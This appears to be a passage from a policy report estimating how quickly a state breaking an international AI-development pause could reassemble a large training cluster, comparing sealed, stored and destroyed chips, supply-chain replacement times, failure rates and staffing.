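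Liquid-cooled racks need leak tests before anyone switches them on. If the owner sealed nitrogen into the cooling loops before storage, a loss of pressure would reveal the leaky ones. In *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues advise filling dry racks and giving them a trial run in a separate room, so that a leak can't damage other equipment. A manufacturer's instructions on ManualsLib, *(Optional) Leakage Test with Nitrogen*, call for a 30-minute check with pressurised water, then 24 hours under pressure. Berkeley Lab's *Systematic Approach for Universal Commissioning Plan for Liquid-cooled Systems* adds flow tests and simulated heat loads. RDP's *Commissioning a Liquid-Cooled AI Rack*, a vendor blog post, allows one to three days per rack, but crews can have hundreds of racks under pressure at once.

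Next, each server needs an operating system and current firmware, the low-level software built into its parts. One computer can install the operating system on all the others over the network. About 10 percent of Imbue's servers failed to start, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables and broken power supplies. Technicians had to unplug and reconnect internal cables in about a quarter of all its servers. At those rates, about 1,250 of the reference cluster's 12,500 servers would fail to start, and about 3,100 would need cables reconnected. Stored servers have an advantage because they worked before, though moving them can loosen cables again.

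Imbue's server clocks were also so far off that security certificates looked invalid, which blocked software installation. Servers whose clock batteries had died in storage would have the same problem, but it is easy to fix.

Technicians then do a burn-in, running the hardware hard enough to expose weak parts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours for each server, plus rack-level tests for newer Nvidia racks. All the servers can run the test at once if the site has enough power. Imbue also tested groups of servers together, and some faults took 12 to 24 hours to appear.

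Network tests can't start until the cabling is installed. Imbue found that the plan for its top tier of switches had produced eight separate networks, and had to rewire the switches. It then sent as much data as possible through every port and disabled the ports that failed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper on training an open language model, reports badly seated cables and servers listed in the wrong order, and calls the hardware vendors' help indispensable.

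| Step | Likely time for the reference cluster | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking and racking | 3–5 weeks | All later steps except the full run, in finished rows |
| Cabling | About 4 weeks with 150 technicians | Racking further rows |
| Leak tests | 1–3 days a rack, hundreds at once | Cabling |
| Firmware and operating system | A few days | Repairs to servers that don't start |
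| Burn-in | 2–24 hours a server, plus repairs | Network tests in other rows |
| Network tests | 1–2 weeks | Small training runs |
| Small training runs | 1–2 weeks | Repairs |
| Full run | Weeks or months | Repairs to spare servers |

Small training runs can start before every network link works. Imbue trained on 100 to 200 servers while it was still fixing links. Only the full run needs nearly all the hardware working, so its start date depends on when the last row of racks is installed and cabled and the network passes its final test.

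### Interruptions in a large run

In ordinary training, all accelerators have to finish a step before any of them can go on, so one failure stops the whole run. Engineers therefore save the state of the model regularly as a checkpoint. After a failure they replace the broken server, and every accelerator restarts from the last checkpoint. If failures are independent, the average time between interruptions is

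M/N

where M is the mean time between failures of one accelerator, including its share of the server and network, and N is the number of accelerators.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one about every three hours. This puts M, the average operating time per chip between interruptions, at about 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes.

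Newer data give 18 to 50 minutes between failures for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 accelerators, which scales to one every 50 minutes on 100,000. The paper's own figure for 100,000 is one every 18 minutes, so very large clusters may fail more often than the formula predicts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200s. That scales to one every 23 minutes, but with so few failures the true figure could be from 15 to 40.

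| Data | M, in years | Reference cluster interrupted every |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | 5.8 | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 accelerators, assuming eight per server | 9.5 | 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, figure for 100,000 | 3.4 | 18 minutes |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 504 B200s | 4.5 | 23 minutes |

How much this matters depends on the recovery time, R, because the share of time left for training is roughly 1 − RN/M. Salpekar and colleagues found that recovery took up to 10 minutes at 100,000 accelerators, which leaves as little as 44 percent of the time for training. Reconnecting the accelerators to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If the reference cluster's 40 percent utilisation counts only the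 time when it is running, and it runs 44 percent of the time, its 29-day run to 10²⁶ FLOP would take 66 days.

Meta's engineers reduced the loss by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of accelerators and giving each group its own copy of the model. When one group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up later. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80 percent, so the same run would take about 37 days.

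Stored accelerators might fail more often at first. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training can activate hidden defects in weak chips that would probably have passed factory tests. If stored accelerators failed twice as often as Meta's, the cluster would stop every nine minutes, and if each recovery took ten minutes, it would never make progress.

The violator could get more done with fewer accelerators. Useful capacity, N(1 − RN/M), is greatest when N = M/2R, which is 45,000 accelerators at this doubled failure rate. They would do as much work as 22,500 that never stopped. The smaller cluster would also recover faster.

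The failure rate should drop once technicians find the worst servers and stop using them. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which operators can avoid by not using failure-prone servers. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3 percent of machines break each week when the hardware is new, but a few bad machines cause most of the trouble. Imbue kept 10 to 20 percent more machines than a training run needed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large systems need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity, based on two and a half years of records on A40, A100 and H100 accelerators. For the reference cluster, that means sealing 5,000 to 20,000 extra accelerators, on top of those needed to replace chips found dead after storage.

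Newer racks need more care because one failure can affect a larger group of accelerators. In a simulation in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a cluster with accelerators in groups of 64 fell to 94 percent availability when 0.1 percent of its accelerators were out of action.

Some faults don't stop the run. *MCCL* (2026) describes network parts that keep working at reduced speed and slow thousands of training steps. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without an error message. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, but the investigations took between several hours and several days.

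### What fits on a disk

A state can keep nearly all the software it needs. Building a complete set of training software from source code can take several hours and tens of gigabytes of disk space, according to AMD's *Bare-metal installation*. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form, or about 16 with the extra information needed to continue training. Four 20-terabyte drives could hold everything, but the owner would have to copy the contents to new drives every few years because drives also age.

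Saved weights can shorten the restart. If the agreement had interrupted a training run at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reference cluster could resume it and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, instead of the 29 it would need to start again.

The software has to be saved as a set that works together. AMD's *Installation and setup* calls for the same software on every server and recommends a single container image, a package that holds a program and almost everything it needs to run. The archive should also include the files that installers normally download and several versions of each driver. Imbue fixed a fault that ran its fans at full speed partly by returning to an older Nvidia driver.

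Nvidia would probably have stopped updating H100 drivers by the end of a ten-year pause. Saved drivers should still work with an equally old operating system, and security updates matter little on a cluster with no internet connection. Changing the firmware would be harder, because Nvidia's accelerators check it for the company's digital signature. The owner could reload saved firmware but couldn't alter it without Nvidia's signing keys. If engineers had retrofitted on-chip controls, as Scher and colleagues hope, a violator might also need a key just to run the chips. The United States could order Nvidia to provide one, but China would have to break the controls.

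A disk can also hold some of what engineers have learned. For example, Imbue's guide explains that training at less than a tenth of the expected speed usually means a network hardware fault such as a dead switch, while 60 to 80 percent suggests a bad link. Imbue has published most of its tests for faulty servers, leaving out one that is specific to its Dell machines and one that Dell developed. But new staff would still need practice in telling one fault from another, and would meet faults that nobody had written down.

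### Loss of experienced staff

No one seems to have studied a team that returned to large training runs after years away, but the industry's early difficulties give some indication of what to expect. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a finding that Meta spent 56 percent of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier large model, dealing with failures. For Llama 3, more than 90 percent of training time was useful. Meta says it and its partners reduced the interruption rate about 50-fold as they learned to run large jobs.

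A new team with good records could learn faster. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a recently introduced type. In March 2025, its first month, 12 percent of the cluster's capacity did useful work, rising to 85 percent in April and 95 percent in June. The engineers who ran it already had experience elsewhere, and the reference cluster is 50 times larger than this one, so beginners would probably take longer.

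The effect of a pause on staff skills would depend on what the agreement still allowed. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running existing models, so technicians would still install servers and replace cables. But experience of very large training runs would fade. If a tenth of the people with that experience left the field each year, about 35 percent would remain after ten years. That could be enough for one cluster in the United States or China, but a smaller country might have nobody left. Rehiring people with this experience could also alert other states.

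Old accelerators have the advantage that engineers have already found most of their faults. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report that better software alone raised H100 utilisation from 34 to 54 percent during 2024 in one test. They also write that in August 2025 even the most advanced operators could not yet do very large training runs on Nvidia's newer 72-accelerator racks. A state that destroyed its H100s and replaced them with an unfamiliar chip would have to repeat this debugging and tuning. *SIGMA*'s engineers, who were also using a new chip, spent four days diagnosing one calculation error in its software and up to two weeks on faults in the model's design.

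| Equipment | Experienced staff | New staff after a long pause |
|---|---|---|
| Powered off in place | 2–4 weeks | 1–3 months |
| Complete racks from storage | 5–8 weeks | 2–4 months |
| Loose accelerators and new servers | 2–4 months | 4–6 months |
| New racks of a familiar design | 5–8 weeks | 2–4 months |
| New chips of an unfamiliar design | 3–9 months | 6–12 months |

These times are rough judgements, counted from when all the equipment has been delivered and a site is ready to when most of the cluster completes a stable run. Loose accelerators take longer because technicians first have to install them in servers. If two technicians need half a day for each server, 300 people would take about eight weeks to finish 12,500 servers.

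### Help from permitted AI systems

AI models could replace some of the missing experience. In *SIGMA*, a language model compares measurements from different servers to find the cause of an unknown fault, and another writes rules that detect the fault if it returns. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures that the system handled without human help rose from 43 to 98 percent, and average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours to about ten minutes. Much of this improvement came from ordinary automation, so the language models' contribution is unclear.

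In a clearer example, *SIGMA* reports that language models helped its engineers find two causes of slowdowns they hadn't known about. One was that the programming language Python was clearing unused memory at different times on different accelerators, a problem Imbue's engineers had found by hand. A new team could therefore quickly answer a question that had once taken an experienced team days. Models have become much better at this kind of engineering since 2025, so they probably save more time now.

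Most of the work in the first weeks is physical, such as carrying servers and reconnecting loose cables, and AI systems can't do it. They would help most after that, when new staff had to find out why a nearly finished cluster kept stopping. With good AI help, new staff might take only a few weeks longer than experienced staff on familiar hardware, instead of one or two months longer. A state could run an open model on a few of its own servers without revealing its plans to a foreign company, and the MIRI draft would leave that help available.

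## Replacing chips that were destroyed

A state that has destroyed its AI chips may still have undeclared chips or chips it runs for purposes the agreement allows, and it may be able to import or manufacture more. Destruction lengthens breakout time only if all these sources are slower than reopening a sealed stockpile, or too small for the cluster the state wants.

### Chips missing from the count

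Suppose a state destroys 90 percent of its declared chips, but its declaration left out 5 percent of its stock. It keeps a tenth of the 95 percent it declared, which is 9.5 percent, plus the missing 5 percent. That leaves it with 14.5 percent of its original stock instead of 10. If f is the share of declared chips that the state destroys and u is the share of its stock missing from the count, it keeps

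1 − f(1 − u)

| Share of declared chips destroyed | Stock left if the count is complete | If the count misses 1.5% | If the count misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.5% | 5.0% |

Deeper cuts require a more accurate count of each state's chips. An error of 5 percent hardly matters if the parties only halve their stocks. But if two states start with ten million H100-equivalents each and destroy 99 percent of what they declare, the one that declared all its chips keeps 100,000, while the one that left out 5 percent keeps 595,000.

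Public information is good enough to trace most chips to an owner. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has done this for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. (The figures appear to be H100-equivalents.) Epoch attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and 3.36 million to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is 5 percent of the total, or ten reference clusters.

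Under Plan A's more optimistic estimate, governments could trace 98.5 percent of chips and would miss about 300,000 of the 20.2 million, or three reference clusters. Governments could do better than Epoch AI because they could demand sales records and send inspectors, but no government has tried such a count. *Introducing Plan A* also reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state using a hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. That calculation is for Plan A, in which other countries keep far more computing capacity than the cheater, so it is weak evidence about a world that has destroyed nearly all its chips.

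Sales records can also be wrong about which country chips are in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The Chinese government could find and declare many of these chips, but other governments would have trouble checking whether it had declared them all.

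A count of owners can miss unsold chips too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out stock that Nvidia and other sellers still hold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic rate, so these chips alone would fill seven reference clusters. A declaration would therefore have to cover manufacturers and their warehouses as well as data centres.

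### Chips still in permitted use

A violator doesn't need replacements if it still has enough accelerators running lawful services. About 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. That would be about 15 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. China would have about 1.8 million if Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is right.

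If both countries destroyed 90 percent of their chips, the United States would keep 1.5 million and China 180,000. Each could still fill a reference cluster of 100,000 with the chips it was allowed to keep. To fall below that number, China would have to destroy more than 94 percent of its stock and the United States more than 99 percent. The 90 percent cut would still limit larger breakouts, since China could no longer fill a cluster of a million.

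Taking 100,000 accelerators would barely disrupt American services. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the US government could get all of them from one company. China would have to take more than half of its remaining chips, which would disrupt its services far more. In both countries the chips would be under inspection, and bandwidth limits might slow training on them.

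The replacement times below assume that the parties have cut permitted stocks so far that a violator has to get new chips.

### Imports before and after a breakout

An agreement might let members buy chips from one another. The treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a book on the risks of superintelligence, propose that members normally approve such sales if the chips go to monitored sites. A state could then lawfully import replacements, install them under inspection and break out later.

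The notes propose restricting chip-making equipment more tightly than chips, because an accelerator is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. They warn in particular of a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws.

China could import more AI chips than it produces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that US policy would allow Chinese companies to buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable accelerators Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. A million H200s would fill nearly ten reference clusters.

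Deliveries may be much smaller. The Institute for Progress writes that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China before it reportedly moved production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. That is well below the 700,000 Reuters reported, perhaps because the two figures cover different stocks. The rules are also unsettled. David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute in June 2026 that the Trump administration still opposed selling China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, but that its policy on advanced chips had become less clear.

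An open breakout would probably end these sales, so China would have to import the chips beforehand. A friendly supplier could still help a violator, but it would give up some of its own computing power. The Institute for Progress argues that when production capacity is fixed, each H200 exported to China loses the United States more computing power than China gains, because the same capacity could have made a newer chip.

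### From blank wafer to server

A new accelerator starts as a blank silicon wafer. Machines build the processor's circuits layer by layer, and technicians test the wafer and cut it into separate processors, or dies. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory on one base. After final tests, another company installs the accelerators in servers.

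Most of these steps depend on a few companies. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the type of process used for most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

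| Step | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 11–17 weeks | About 190,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 5-nanometre lines in late 2025 |
| Wafer testing and cutting | 1–4 weeks | Not a separate limit |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 26 weeks, at the same time as the wafer work | $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 |
| Packaging, assembly and final tests | 6–10 weeks | TSMC: 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 90,000–110,000 expected by the end of 2026 |
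| Installation in servers | 2–4 weeks | Depends on the assembler |

The output figures and the times for testing and packaging come from Epoch AI. The other times are rough estimates. The one for wafer processing assumes about 80 layers at a day to a day and a half each. Epoch's figure of ten weeks for processors starts when the wafer is finished, so it doesn't cover the full time needed to make a chip from scratch. The full process takes eight to nine months if the manufacturer also has to make the memory, or five to eight if it has memory in stock.

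Replacing one cluster would take a small share of the industry's output. If each wafer yields 40 working H100 dies, the reference cluster needs 2,500 wafers, less than half a day's output from TSMC's 5-nanometre lines. Its memory would cost about $120 million at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, equal to one day of world production. Late-2025 shipments imply roughly 24 H100-equivalents per packaged wafer, so the cluster would need 4,200 packaging wafers, which TSMC could process in about a day and a half at its expected capacity for the end of 2026.

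Memory and packaging have the least spare capacity. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers. Phones and computers used much of the remaining wafers. Epoch AI also finds that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and the end of 2025. In a shortage, a government replacing destroyed chips would have to take memory from other buyers, but it would need very little of the total supply.

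### Running, idle and dismantled plants

A simple formula gives the replacement time:

replacement time = L + N/r

L is the delay before the first chips arrive, N is the number of chips the state needs, and r is the monthly chip output it can use. The replacement time ends when the servers are ready for delivery. Work on the site and network can continue during this time.

Sales figures give r for plants that are already making AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, lists 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Together they shipped about 1.5 million a month. At that rate, the industry could replace the reference cluster in two days and all 20.2 million H100-equivalents in about 13 months.

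These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its estimates have 90 percent confidence intervals spanning about a factor of two. Like Voronoi, it compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, though 16-bit arithmetic usually gives similar ratios. Halving r would matter little to a state with access to most of this output, but a lot to China.

**When plants are running,** L is short because AI chips at every stage of production are already moving through them. A government could seize the finished chips and each new batch as it arrived. If the plants had switched to phone or computer chips, the government would have to start from blank wafers, which would take about nine months. The processor lines would be in working order, since AI chips use only a small part of their capacity. Memory companies would probably have switched to making ordinary memory, so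 the stacking equipment might need work.

An idle plant takes longer to restart because chip-making requires extremely clean air and water and precisely adjusted machines. Technicians have to clean and recalibrate the equipment, then process test wafers until enough of the chips work. Even short stoppages cause long delays. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and took about six weeks to return to nearly normal output. A fire at Renesas's plant in Naka, Japan, in March 2021 damaged only a small part of the equipment, but the plant took about three months to return to full output.

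Both plants had kept their staff, suppliers and customers. After several years without production, restarting a plant seems more likely to take six to nine months, and making the first chips would take another nine. A plant would recover faster if it had kept its air filters and pumps running or had continued to make a few chips.

Rebuilding a dismantled plant takes years even when the equipment is available. TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona took about three and a half years, from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Packaging and server assembly bring the total to about four years. TSMC was able to buy machines from working suppliers and bring experienced engineers from Taiwan. If ASML and its suppliers had closed too, a state would first have to recreate their machines, so Scher and colleagues' estimate of a "decade or more" to rebuild the whole supply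 chain is plausible.

The table applies the formula to a reference cluster. The values of r for running AI plants come from current output, and all other values are assumptions.

| Condition of the plants | United States supplied by Taiwan and South Korea: L in months, r per month | Replacement time in months | China: L in months, r per month | Replacement time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, making AI chips | 0.5; 1,460,000 | 0.6 | 0.5; 40,000 | 3 |
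| Running, making other chips | 9; 500,000 | 9 | 9; 20,000 | 14 |
| Idle for several years | 15; 200,000 | 16 | 18; 20,000 | 23 |
| Dismantled, equipment makers still working | 48; 100,000 | 49 | 72; 20,000 | 77 |

The formula assumes steady output from the day the first chips arrive. New plants usually start slowly and waste many chips, so the last two rows are probably too optimistic about output after L.

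For N/r alone to reach a year, output would have to fall to about 8,300 H100-equivalents a month, or 0.6 percent of the late-2025 rate. An agreement could set that limit, but a violator would ignore it and run the machines at full speed, so the parties would have to remove equipment until the plants could not exceed it.

Removing packaging lines would disrupt other industries the least, because nearly all of their output goes to AI chips. Removing processor lines would also cut off supplies for phones and computers. But packaging lines are easier to rebuild. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC added about 23,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity during 2024 and another 32,500 during 2025. A line handling 1,400 wafers a month could package the chips for the reference cluster in three months. A state with the right machines and engineers could probably build such a line within about a year, so losing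 its packaging lines would delay it much less than losing its processor plants.

New plants are a poor source of chips for a secret breakout. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant for frontier AI chips would have to be too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years.

### The United States and China

The United States has access to far more chip production than China does, but much of it is abroad. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that the country depends on Taiwan for chip fabrication and packaging, and that moving this work to the US will take years. The country also depends heavily on South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung, for memory. Micron is American but makes most of its HBM in Asia.

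The replacement time of 0.6 months depends on Taiwan and South Korea continuing to supply a country that had just broken an agreement. They might refuse, or China might block the shipments. The United States could still make processors in Arizona, but it would need more packaging capacity and a source of memory. If getting both took 18 months and the new lines then made 20,000 H100-equivalents a month, replacing the reference cluster would take 23 months. Stocks of finished chips or memory would greatly shorten this, and the chips in Nvidia's warehouses could make new production unnecessary.

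China controls more of its own supply, but its output is low. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that Chinese factories were likely to make fewer than half a million H200-class accelerators in 2026, or about 40,000 a month. That is consistent with Huawei's shipments in late 2025, which averaged 44,000 H100-equivalents a month. Both figures are about 3 percent of what Nvidia and the other American companies shipped each month.

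Larger targets widen the difference. By the formula, with plants running, the United States would need 1.2 months to replace a million H100-equivalents, and China would need just over two years. China could shorten this by expanding its factories, but US policy is meant to prevent that. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and its main subsystems, though Feith complains that the administration has not yet implemented them.

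High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit China's chip production most, because none of the three established producers is Chinese. China's output of 40,000 chips a month could fall sharply once it had used up its imported memory, unless domestic producers could replace those imports. If output fell to 10,000, replacing the reference cluster would take 10.5 months instead of three. A smaller state with no chip industry would depend entirely on imports and hidden chips, so destruction would delay it most.

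### Newer chips in place of old ones

By January 2026, Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from the B300 and less than 10 percent from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A state that destroyed 100,000 H100s would have trouble finding new ones and would probably replace them with better chips.

Even the older B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so 44,000 of them would be enough for the reference cluster. If the state replaced each H100 with a B200, it would have 228,000 H100-equivalents. The old hall might not have enough electricity to run them all, but the state would still get about 1.6 times the computing capacity for the same chip power. Destroying the chips could therefore delay the state's first training run but leave it with a faster cluster than if the chips had been stored.

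The size of this gain depends on how long manufacturers have been free to improve their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70 percent of the capacity, so most of the chips a violator could buy or seize would be recent. If an agreement stopped both production and design, a rebuilt plant would start with the old designs and might take years to match them.

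China may gain nothing from replacing destroyed chips. If it destroyed its Nvidia accelerators and could no longer import any, it would have to use Huawei's less efficient chips and get its training software working on them. Storing chips instead of destroying them would therefore benefit China more than the United States, because China would find it harder to replace them with anything as good.

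## Breakout times compared, from start to working cluster

A violator can prepare its chips, network and site at the same time, but it can't finish installation until it has all three. The slowest of them sets the pace:

breakout time = max(C, W, S) + I

C, W and S are the times until the chips, the network equipment and the site are ready, and I is the time for installation and start-up. For stored chips, C is the time to retrieve and repair them. For destroyed chips, C is the time to replace them, L + N/r, where L is the delay before the first new chips arrive, N is the number of chips needed and r is monthly output.

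The formula slightly overestimates breakout time because crews can install the first rows while other equipment is still arriving. This matters most when a small factory delivers the chips over many months, since most of the cluster may be running before the last chips arrive. The formula also leaves out competition for staff, but this would hardly matter in a large country because the whole job takes fewer than 600 people: 100 technicians to collect transceivers, 300 to repair servers and 150 to connect cables.

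### Estimates for the five starting states

The table below gives low, central and high estimates for the reference cluster, in months. The totals are this report's own estimates, built from the component times. In the low case, the state has experienced staff and a hall in good condition. In the high case, its staff are new and its hall is neglected or was never meant for AI. The central replacement times are about halfway between those for the United States and China, and assume that operating plants have switched to making other kinds of chip.

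| Starting state | Chips | Network | Site | Installation and start-up | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off in place | 0 / 0.5 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 1 / 4 | 0.5 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Stored as complete racks | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.5 / 2 / 8 | 1.2 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 12 |
| Stored as loose accelerators without network equipment | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 4 / 15 | 0.5 / 2 / 8 | 2 / 4 / 6 | 4 / 8 / 21 |
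| Chips destroyed while chip plants run | 0.6 / 12 / 14 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.5 / 2 / 8 | 1.2 / 2 / 12 | 2 / 14 / 26 |
| Chips destroyed and chip plants stopped | 16 / 20 / 77 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.5 / 2 / 8 | 1.2 / 2 / 12 | 17 / 22 / 89 |

The retrieval times are guesses. The high estimate includes eight weeks for 300 people to move working accelerators between servers. The network times for loose accelerators include the time to obtain 12,500 new servers, which might be two to four months (also a guess), or 15 months if the state also has to replace the boards that hold the NVLink switches.

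The storage rows assume that the violator uses only its stockpile, and the rows for destroyed chips assume that it has no other accelerators.

In the central case for complete racks, the state opens its warehouse on the first day, and technicians spend a month testing the racks and replacing dead accelerators. Over the first two months, other teams collect switches and transceivers from ordinary data centres, while engineers refill the cooling loops and restart the chillers in an old AI hall. Installation then takes two more months, so the cluster works after four, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Repairing the chips faster would not save time, because the racks are already ready a month before the network and the site. Speeding up only the network or only the site would not help either, because the other would still take two months.

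That central value is a little too short. If the network and the site each have an even chance of being ready within two months, and their delays are unrelated, both will be ready by then only a quarter of the time. This barely affects the estimate for destroyed chips, because replacing them usually takes far longer than any other step. The true difference between storage and destruction is therefore probably slightly smaller than the difference between the central estimates. The low and high totals are extremes because they assume that every step goes well or every step goes badly, which is unlikely.

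How the chips are stored matters about as much as whether they are stored or destroyed. Storing them as loose accelerators instead of sealing them in their hall raises the central estimate of breakout time from two months to eight. Destroying them adds another six months if chip plants keep running. *How to Catch a GPU* treats the complete shutdown of a facility as reliable even when monitoring leaves some doubt. Shutdown may be reliable while inspectors are present, but a breakout can start fastest from a shut-down facility.

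Removing the links between chips requires no new technology. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists it among the measures that governments could securely implement with a year's preparation.

### When destruction adds no delay

Stored chips are usually ready before the network and site. Destroying the chips instead of sealing them then lengthens breakout only by the time spent waiting for replacement chips after the network and site are both ready. If the replacements arrive before then, breakout takes the same time either way, apart from any difference in installation.

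The next table uses central values for everything except the site. A site might take two months to prepare if the state has a suitable hall, eight if it has to convert an ordinary one, and 18 if it builds on empty land with government priority.

| State of the chips | Site ready after 2 months | After 8 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored as complete racks | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Destroyed, plants still making AI chips | 4 | 10 | 20 |
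| Destroyed, plants making other chips | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Destroyed, plants idle | 22 | 22 | 22 |

If plants still make AI chips, destroying the stockpile rather than sealing it adds no breakout time in any column. If they have switched to other chips, destruction adds ten months for a state with a hall almost ready, four for a state converting an ordinary data centre, and none for a state that has to build from scratch. Even if the plants are idle, destruction adds only two months for a state that needs 18 months for its site.

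For the same reason, two measures against a breakout may together delay it by less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an agreement destroys the chips, which take 12 months to replace, and also strips the AI halls, so that a violator needs eight months to prepare a site. The violator can prepare the site while replacing the chips, so the breakout takes 14 months, as long as it would if the halls had survived. Stripping the halls while keeping the chips in racks would raise breakout time from four months to ten. This adds more than half the delay that destruction would, and the owners keep their chips. It works only if the violator has no other suitable hall.

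All else being equal, a state with sealed chips can never take longer to break out than one whose chips were destroyed, because it can also order new chips. A state with loose accelerators might well order new ones. If plants were still making AI chips, it could leave the old ones in storage and install new servers within about four months instead of eight.

Destroying chips is generally pointless if they can be replaced quickly, but it can delay a breakout if the replacements are unfamiliar. Suppose China destroyed its Nvidia accelerators while Huawei's production lines were running. It could replace the reference cluster in three months, but engineers who had mainly used Nvidia chips might need another six to get training working on Huawei's. The breakout would then take nine months, compared with four if China had kept the Nvidia racks.

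### Smaller and larger clusters

A cluster a tenth the size needs fewer parts and a much smaller hall. The estimates below assume one month for the site, one month for the network (two if the accelerators are loose), and half the reference cluster's installation time.

For a cluster ten times the size, installation takes twice as long, and the network takes six months, or 12 with loose accelerators. The site takes 12 months, which is Finke's figure for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre. Chips sealed in place already have a site and network, so they need only two months of preparation. All these values except Finke's are assumptions.

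| Starting state | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1,000,000, United States | 1,000,000, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered off in place | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Complete racks | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Loose accelerators | 4 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Chips destroyed, plants making other chips | 10 | 14 | 16 | 63 |
| Chips destroyed, plants idle | 18 | 22 | 24 | 72 |

For the largest cluster, destroying the chips would delay the United States no longer than storing them in racks, provided chip plants are running. Replacing a million H100-equivalents would take the United States about 11 months, while the site would take 12 months to build. If the government took over several existing AI halls instead of building a new one, the network would become the slowest part for stored racks. The racks would then be working after ten months, compared with 15 for replacement chips.

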